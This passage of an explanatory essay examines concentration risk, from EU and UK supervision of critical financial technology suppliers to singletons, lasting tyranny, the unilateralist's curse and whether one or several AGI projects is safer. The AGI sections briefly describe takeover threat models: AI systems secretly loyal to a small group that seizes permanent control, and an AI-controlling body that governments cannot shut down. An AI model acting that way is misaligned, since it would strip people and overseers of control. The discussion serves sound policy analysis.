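If a supplier is too useful or too hard to replace, governments can try to make it more reliable. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, sets rules for managing technology risks, reporting incidents and testing systems. Under *Article 29, Preliminary Assessment Of ICT Concentration Risk At Entity Level*, firms must weigh the benefits and costs of alternatives, such as using different technology providers, but they don't have to choose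 the more diverse option.

DORA also lets European authorities supervise suppliers they consider critical. The authorities began their search for these suppliers with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 providers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Each provider's lead overseer can demand information, inspect the provider and recommend changes, and DORA allows financial penalties in some circumstances. Specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said such companies would probably meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators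 consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury chooses them, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise them jointly. The regulators can gather information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. They began supervising the first four (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) on 13 July 2026.

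On 17 November the Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock supplies investment-management technology, so the regime isn't limited to cloud companies. Form3, a payments company, runs its service on several cloud providers at once. A bank that relies only on Form3 therefore has a single supplier, but some diversity in the cloud providers behind it.

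One advantage of supervision over a private backup is that a safer supplier benefits all its customers. In the purchasing example, halving the supplier's chance of failure would save the company $1 million a year without a second contract. If a hundred such companies depended on the same supplier, they would save $100 million a year between them. But if the supplier did fail, they would still all lose their supply at once.

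Supervisors also have to pick the right suppliers. Some of the most disruptive incidents in finance in the 18 months before the EU published its list involved providers that weren't on it, according to A-Team Insight's *DORA CTPP List Published, But Who's Missing?*. Even if supervisors pick the right suppliers, their influence may be limited when the parent company is abroad, as Clancy and Pielichata (2026) warn in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*. The EU and British authorities agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on supervision, which may help with suppliers they share but doesn't give either power over an American parent.

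Walker (2026) reports in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* that outside suppliers caused only about a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA. That share doesn't measure the harm done, and one supplier's outage can affect far more people than many failures inside individual banks. But it is a reason to doubt that supervising a few large suppliers will prevent most outages.

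Both regimes leave financial firms responsible for their own contingency plans. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that supervision doesn't replace existing rules on outsourcing and resilience. A bank that cancelled its backup because regulators were supervising its main provider would be taking the kind of risk Sagan warned about.

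It is too early to say whether supervision costs less than the losses it prevents. By early December 2026, the British regime had been supervising companies for less than five months, and regulators were still asking how to recover the cost, with responses due by 19 January 2027. In an earlier consultation, suppliers wanted to limit compliance costs, while the financial firms that depend on them wanted more accountability and information, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

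## Concentration at the scale of civilisation

Most of the recoveries described so far depended on people the failure hadn't reached. American parents eventually got formula from Britain, and American hospitals got fluids from Baxter's plants abroad. If a failure reached all of humanity, nobody would be left to send supplies or demonstrate a working alternative, and the loss could be permanent.

### One decision-maker for the world

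In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could also leave most of life alone, as liberal governments do. A world government would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach, because they could oppose it.

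The main attraction of a singleton is that it could stop contests that every participant would rather avoid. Bostrom's examples include arms races and a rush to colonise space that uses up the resources the colonists are competing for. A singleton could also prevent one state or person from using a sudden technological lead to dominate everyone else.

The main drawback of a singleton is that if it goes bad, so does the whole civilisation. "All the eggs are in one basket," Bostrom writes. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it or intervene, and its reformers can point to better-run countries. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures.

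Losing outside pressure can matter more than the chance of becoming a tyranny in the first place. Suppose a free state has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny in each generation, and a tyranny has a 20 per cent chance of ending, largely because of outside pressure. In the long run, states spend a fifth of their time as tyrannies (5 / (5 + 20)). Now suppose a world government is half as likely to become a tyranny, at 2.5 per cent, but a world tyranny, with no outside pressure, has only a 1 per cent chance of ending in each generation. The world would then spend about 71 per cent of its time under tyranny (2.5 / (2.5 + 1)).

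Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. This would resemble the root name server that runs three different programs under one operator. The societies could learn from one another's mistakes, but a bad decision by the singleton could still affect them all.

### Lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks world government could lead to a tyranny that lasts for centuries. Writing for Econlib (2005), he observes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China both became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan therefore sees succession as the key to a regime's survival. A totalitarian state that competes with free ones falls dangerously behind unless it exposes its future leaders to outside ideas. A totalitarian world government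 would have no competitors, so it could keep those ideas out.

In an extract published by Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Caplan more or less admits that this is a guess, but a calculation shows how stable such a government would have to be. If leaders change every 20 years, a regime has to survive 50 successions to last a thousand years. With a 20 per cent risk of collapse or reform at each succession, its chance of lasting that long would be about one in 70,000. For an even chance, the risk at each succession would have to fall to about 1.4 per cent.

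No modern totalitarian state has shown that it can last indefinitely. *Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability* argues that people's fear of an everlasting dictatorship owes more to *Nineteen Eighty-Four* than to history, and 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, considers the risk much lower than Caplan does. But there has never been a world government, so we have no historical evidence of how long a tyranny would last without rivals. North Korea's dictatorship has survived two successions even with a rich, free rival next door.

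Ilya Somin, in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, adds that people harmed by a world government could not escape it by moving elsewhere. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, takes the opposite view, that people who worry about catastrophes dwell on the risks of government and neglect those of anarchy.

A comparison between separate states and a world government has to count both the risk of war and the risk of tyranny. Suppose that separate states have a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation in a war, and that a world government would reduce this to 4 per cent but bring a 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the total risk falls only slightly, to about 9 per cent. If the chance of tyranny is 7 per cent, the total rises to nearly 11 per cent, and separate states are safer.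 Nobody knows the real probabilities well enough to say which arrangement is safer.

### Fixed values and a single culture

A civilisation could make a permanent mistake without a tyrant imposing it. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) lists a bad world that most of its inhabitants want as one possible permanent disaster. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) calls the general danger value lock-in, meaning that one set of values prevails for an extremely long time. Slavery was common and widely accepted for most of recorded history, so a power able to fix the world's values in 1700 might have made it permanent. MacAskill thinks today's values probably contain comparable mistakes.

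MacAskill therefore favours a world in which different societies try different ways of living and people can move towards the better ones. This applies Stirling's case for diversity under ignorance to morality. MacAskill recognises that such openness also leaves room for a movement that wants to end it, so keeping values open may require making some rules permanent, such as free speech and free movement.

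In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and other essays, the economist Robin Hanson worries about a gradual process that nobody controls. He argues that humanity used to have thousands of small cultures, many of them poor and exposed to famine, disease and war. Cultures with harmful habits tended to shrink or disappear, and others copied the successful ones. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged most of these cultures into a few very large ones, which rarely die. Their norms still change quickly, but little removes the bad changes. Hanson's main example is the fall in birth rates across most of the world.

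Hanson contrasts this with business. Company cultures often go bad too, but there are many companies, and the ones that go bad lose customers to the others. A world with one culture has no such competitors, like an economy with one company.

The argument points to a real drawback of uniformity, though it is harder to test than the claims about banks or crops. Falling birth rates may come from contraception and education, which many people would choose in any culture. Selection among cultures was also brutal, since it often worked through starvation and conquest. Some variation remains, too. Hanson expects small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to make up a growing share of the population, so humanity could survive even if the dominant culture failed.

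### Separate settlements as insurance

Some people hope to protect humanity by settling other planets. As with backup generators, how much this would help depends on which dangers the settlements share. Suppose each settlement has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed over some period. The table gives the chance of losing all of them, calculated with the beta-factor model.

| Shared part of the 10% risk | One settlement | Two settlements | Three settlements |
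|---|---|---|---|
| 8 percentage points | 10% | 8.04% | 8.00% |
| 1 percentage point | 10% | 1.81% | 1.07% |

In the first case, the second settlement removes only a fifth of the risk, and the third removes almost none. In the second case, the second settlement removes about four fifths of the risk.

Ord thinks many of the largest risks are shared between planets. An asteroid would hit only one planet, but disease, war, tyranny and bad values that become permanent are partly shared, because each is more likely to reach a second planet if it has taken hold on the first. Ord considers the risk from a hostile superintelligent AI almost completely shared, since the AI could follow people wherever they went.

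Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) over the next century at about one in six, or 17 per cent. Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards contribute only about 0.01 percentage points. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage contribute about 0.1 points each, engineered pandemics about 3 and AI about 10. Even if a second settlement gave complete protection against everything on this list except AI, it would remove less than 4 of the 17 points. Ord stresses that the figures are rough judgements, but they would have to be very wrong for settlement to be a good defence against most of the danger.

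A settlement also has to be able to survive without Earth. If it needs medicines or machine parts from Earth, a disaster on Earth would destroy it too, but more slowly. A well-stocked refuge on Earth could probably protect against some of the same disasters at a small fraction of the price.

More space settlements could create new dangers. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that independent worlds might go to war, and that the technology for steering asteroids away from a planet could also steer them towards it.

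### When the danger comes from having many actors

Deudney's objection also applies to Earth. If any one of many actors can cause a disaster, spreading power more widely makes a disaster more likely. Bostrom developed this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

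Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew that before doing the physics. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 in a world of 8 billion, would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment.

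Persuading half of the people willing to attack civilisation to change their minds would reduce the danger surprisingly little. If the number of attackers needed to ruin civilisation is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000, cutting the number of willing attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 reduces the danger by only about 8 percentage points. Bostrom likewise suggests that halving their number might cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

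Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

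A catastrophe could come from many actors, a few, or a single united world. If new weapons made it safe to strike first, two frightened superpowers could cause one. A scientific experiment with an unsuspected danger could destroy even a perfectly united world. A far worse form of global warming could result from billions of people each doing a little damage without intending any harm.

Bostrom sees only two general solutions: policing that can stop almost any individual from preparing mass destruction, and global governance that can stop states. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which AI monitors continuously. He calculates that this would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. It might be too late to start building such a system once a danger appears, because it would take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead.

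Bostrom concedes that global governance could create a world order with a single point of failure. He doesn't claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true or that the benefits of these measures outweigh the drawbacks. In his Overcoming Bias blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage over time, because he has seen no data series that shows it. He also warns against basing policy on extreme but very unlikely cases.

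A single discovery could change the situation abruptly, so the lack of a trend offers limited reassurance. But this argument is hard to refute because it doesn't depend on evidence of a trend, and a government could use it to justify almost any amount of surveillance, much as the supporter of a costly power station can always give diversity more weight. Hanson's warning applies most strongly to permanent, general powers, and less to specific precautions against dangers that are already visible, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

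### The unilateralist's curse

Having many actors can be dangerous even if they all mean well. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, released a dozen or two imported European rabbits, expecting little harm. Many other people could have done the same, but one was enough, and the rabbits overran large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this as an example of a general problem. When each of several people can act alone, the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable opinion of the plan, and that person has probably overestimated it.

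One of their imaginary cases involves 20 countries, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Suppose the true value of doing this is −1, so it is harmful, and each country's estimate of the value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each country then has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the plan beneficial. The chance that at least one country makes this mistake is about 50 per cent with four countries and 97 per cent with 20.

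The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block a plan, as each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can. The table shows the outcomes for 20 countries under three rules, for one plan with a true value of −1 and another of +1.

| Who has to approve | Chance that the harmful plan goes ahead | Chance that the beneficial plan goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one country | 97% | Almost 100% |
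| A majority | Less than 0.01% | More than 99.9% |
| All 20 countries | Almost 0% | 3% |

Majority voting does well because the countries make independent mistakes, which mostly cancel out. When each country can act alone, that independence makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead by mistake. If all 20 relied on one scientific forecast and made the same error, the harmful plan would go ahead 16 per cent of the time under any of the three rules. Diverse judgement is therefore dangerous when the most optimistic person can act without the others' agreement, although it is valuable when people combine their opinions.

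Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies:

- People can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. This is difficult if the information is itself dangerous.
- Each person can demand stronger evidence, knowing that the others have held back. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when true values vary as much as the errors do, each of four people should act only if the estimate is above 1. For a plan worth −1, this cuts the chance that somebody acts from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent.
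- People can defer to a law, a vote or a guess at how a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, though not that person's own mistakes.

In 1974, American biologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

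An obvious objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly support their principle. They answer that people may remember the successful rebels and forget the others, and suggest that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful correction.

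The harm a mistake could do seems a better guide than the historical average. Other scientists can ignore a published theory that is unpopular and turns out to be wrong, but nobody can take back an organism that has spread across a continent.

### One AI project or several

Nearly all of these arguments arise in the dispute over who should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some people want a single Western project, which in practice would be American, instead of several competing companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the two arrangements and tentatively concludes that a single project would be worse.

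The best argument for a single project is that competitors may neglect safety to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. A winner with precaution s causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

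If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ / (ne)

or zero if this is negative. Some examples:

| Conditions | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, skill matters little (e = 1, μ = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| Half the enmity (e = 0.5, μ = 1) | 0% | 60% |
| Full enmity, skill matters more (e = 1, μ = 4) | 0% | 20% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, but other conditions can matter just as much. Two teams that can tolerate each other's success are safer than two bitter enemies. Information can also increase the risk. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team learns how skilled it is, because a weak team then knows that it can win only by taking fewer precautions.

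The model assumes that a team can eliminate all danger by being careful enough, so a single team with no rivals would never cause a disaster. Real developers might not know how to make a powerful system safe even with plenty of time. The model also leaves out regulation and customers who prefer safer products, both of which Forethought expects to limit racing between Western companies. Merging those companies wouldn't end the race with China. Forethought thinks China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal American technology.

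The effect on security is also uncertain. A commenter on the forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* imagines that a spy has a 50 per cent chance of stealing from a single project. With three projects, the chance of stealing from each might fall to 33 per cent, but the chance of succeeding at least once would be 70 per cent, which is another instance of the weakest-link problem. A co-author of the post replied that what matters is whether security is good enough, and expected that the American government could protect two to five projects.

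Forethought objects to a single AI project mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have reasons to sell their best systems widely and the expertise to expose one another's misconduct. A single project could keep its most capable systems for itself, and would probably work closely with the government. That would make it easier for a small group to seize permanent control, perhaps with AI systems secretly loyal to that group. Rules could require the project to share access, but it might ignore them once it was powerful enough.

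The forum discussion added another argument for fewer projects, based on Bostrom's urn. If each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a catastrophically hostile AI, five projects have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one. The reply was that one good project might rescue the rest, by finding a reliable way to make AI safe or strong evidence that the usual methods are dangerous. If each project has a 40 per cent chance of doing that, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of the five will succeed.

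Which of these effects matters more depends on whether a safe AI could protect people from a hostile one. The critic doubted that it could, because they thought destroying was easier than defending. The author thought that one good project would matter more over the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. Projects that use similar methods may also make the same mistakes, in which case extra projects would add less to both the danger and the hope. The author later became more worried about racing, and judged that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

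By January 2026 Forethought was exploring ways to share control of a single AGI project. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run it day to day, while other countries would have real influence over a few decisions. One paper in the series warns that if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government that nobody had voted for. It therefore recommends a coalition of democracies, explicitly temporary arrangements, and benefits and credible reassurances for countries outside the coalition.

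### Common control of a few dangerous acts

Another proposal in the Forethought series would put only the most dangerous AI abilities under common control, particularly the ability to do AI research. Other developers could keep developing AI for purposes such as forecasting. Forethought isn't sure that developers can separate these abilities, since a system good at one kind of reasoning may be good at other kinds.

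Bostrom similarly suggests that governments could have a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. This would concentrate one service and leave the rest of biology dispersed. The supply of DNA would become more fragile, but a month's delay to a laboratory's order does much less harm than an epidemic in a city.

Narrow control works only if the dangerous act is easy to recognise and needs something scarce. Enriching uranium takes large, specialised plants, so inspectors can look for them without watching everybody. They could not do the same if a bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery.

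Control can also be shared. Bostrom describes surveillance systems that would operate only with the permission of several independent parties. Suppose seven parties each hold a key, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable in an emergency.

| Keys needed | Chance that corrupt keyholders can misuse the system | Chance that nobody can use it in an emergency |
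|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 7 | 52% | 1 in 10 million |
| Any 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| All 7 | 1 in 10 million | 52% |

With a single keyholder, both chances would be 10 per cent, so requiring four keys out of seven makes each failure more than 30 times less likely. But if one government appoints all seven keyholders, and they are corrupt whenever the government is, the chance of misuse returns to 10 per cent.

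Keys also protect people only while the keyholders can enforce their refusal. Governments can shut down a body that controls only DNA manufacture if it abuses its position, because it depends on them for money, premises and police. A body that controls the world's most powerful AI might not need governments, so they might be unable to shut it down.
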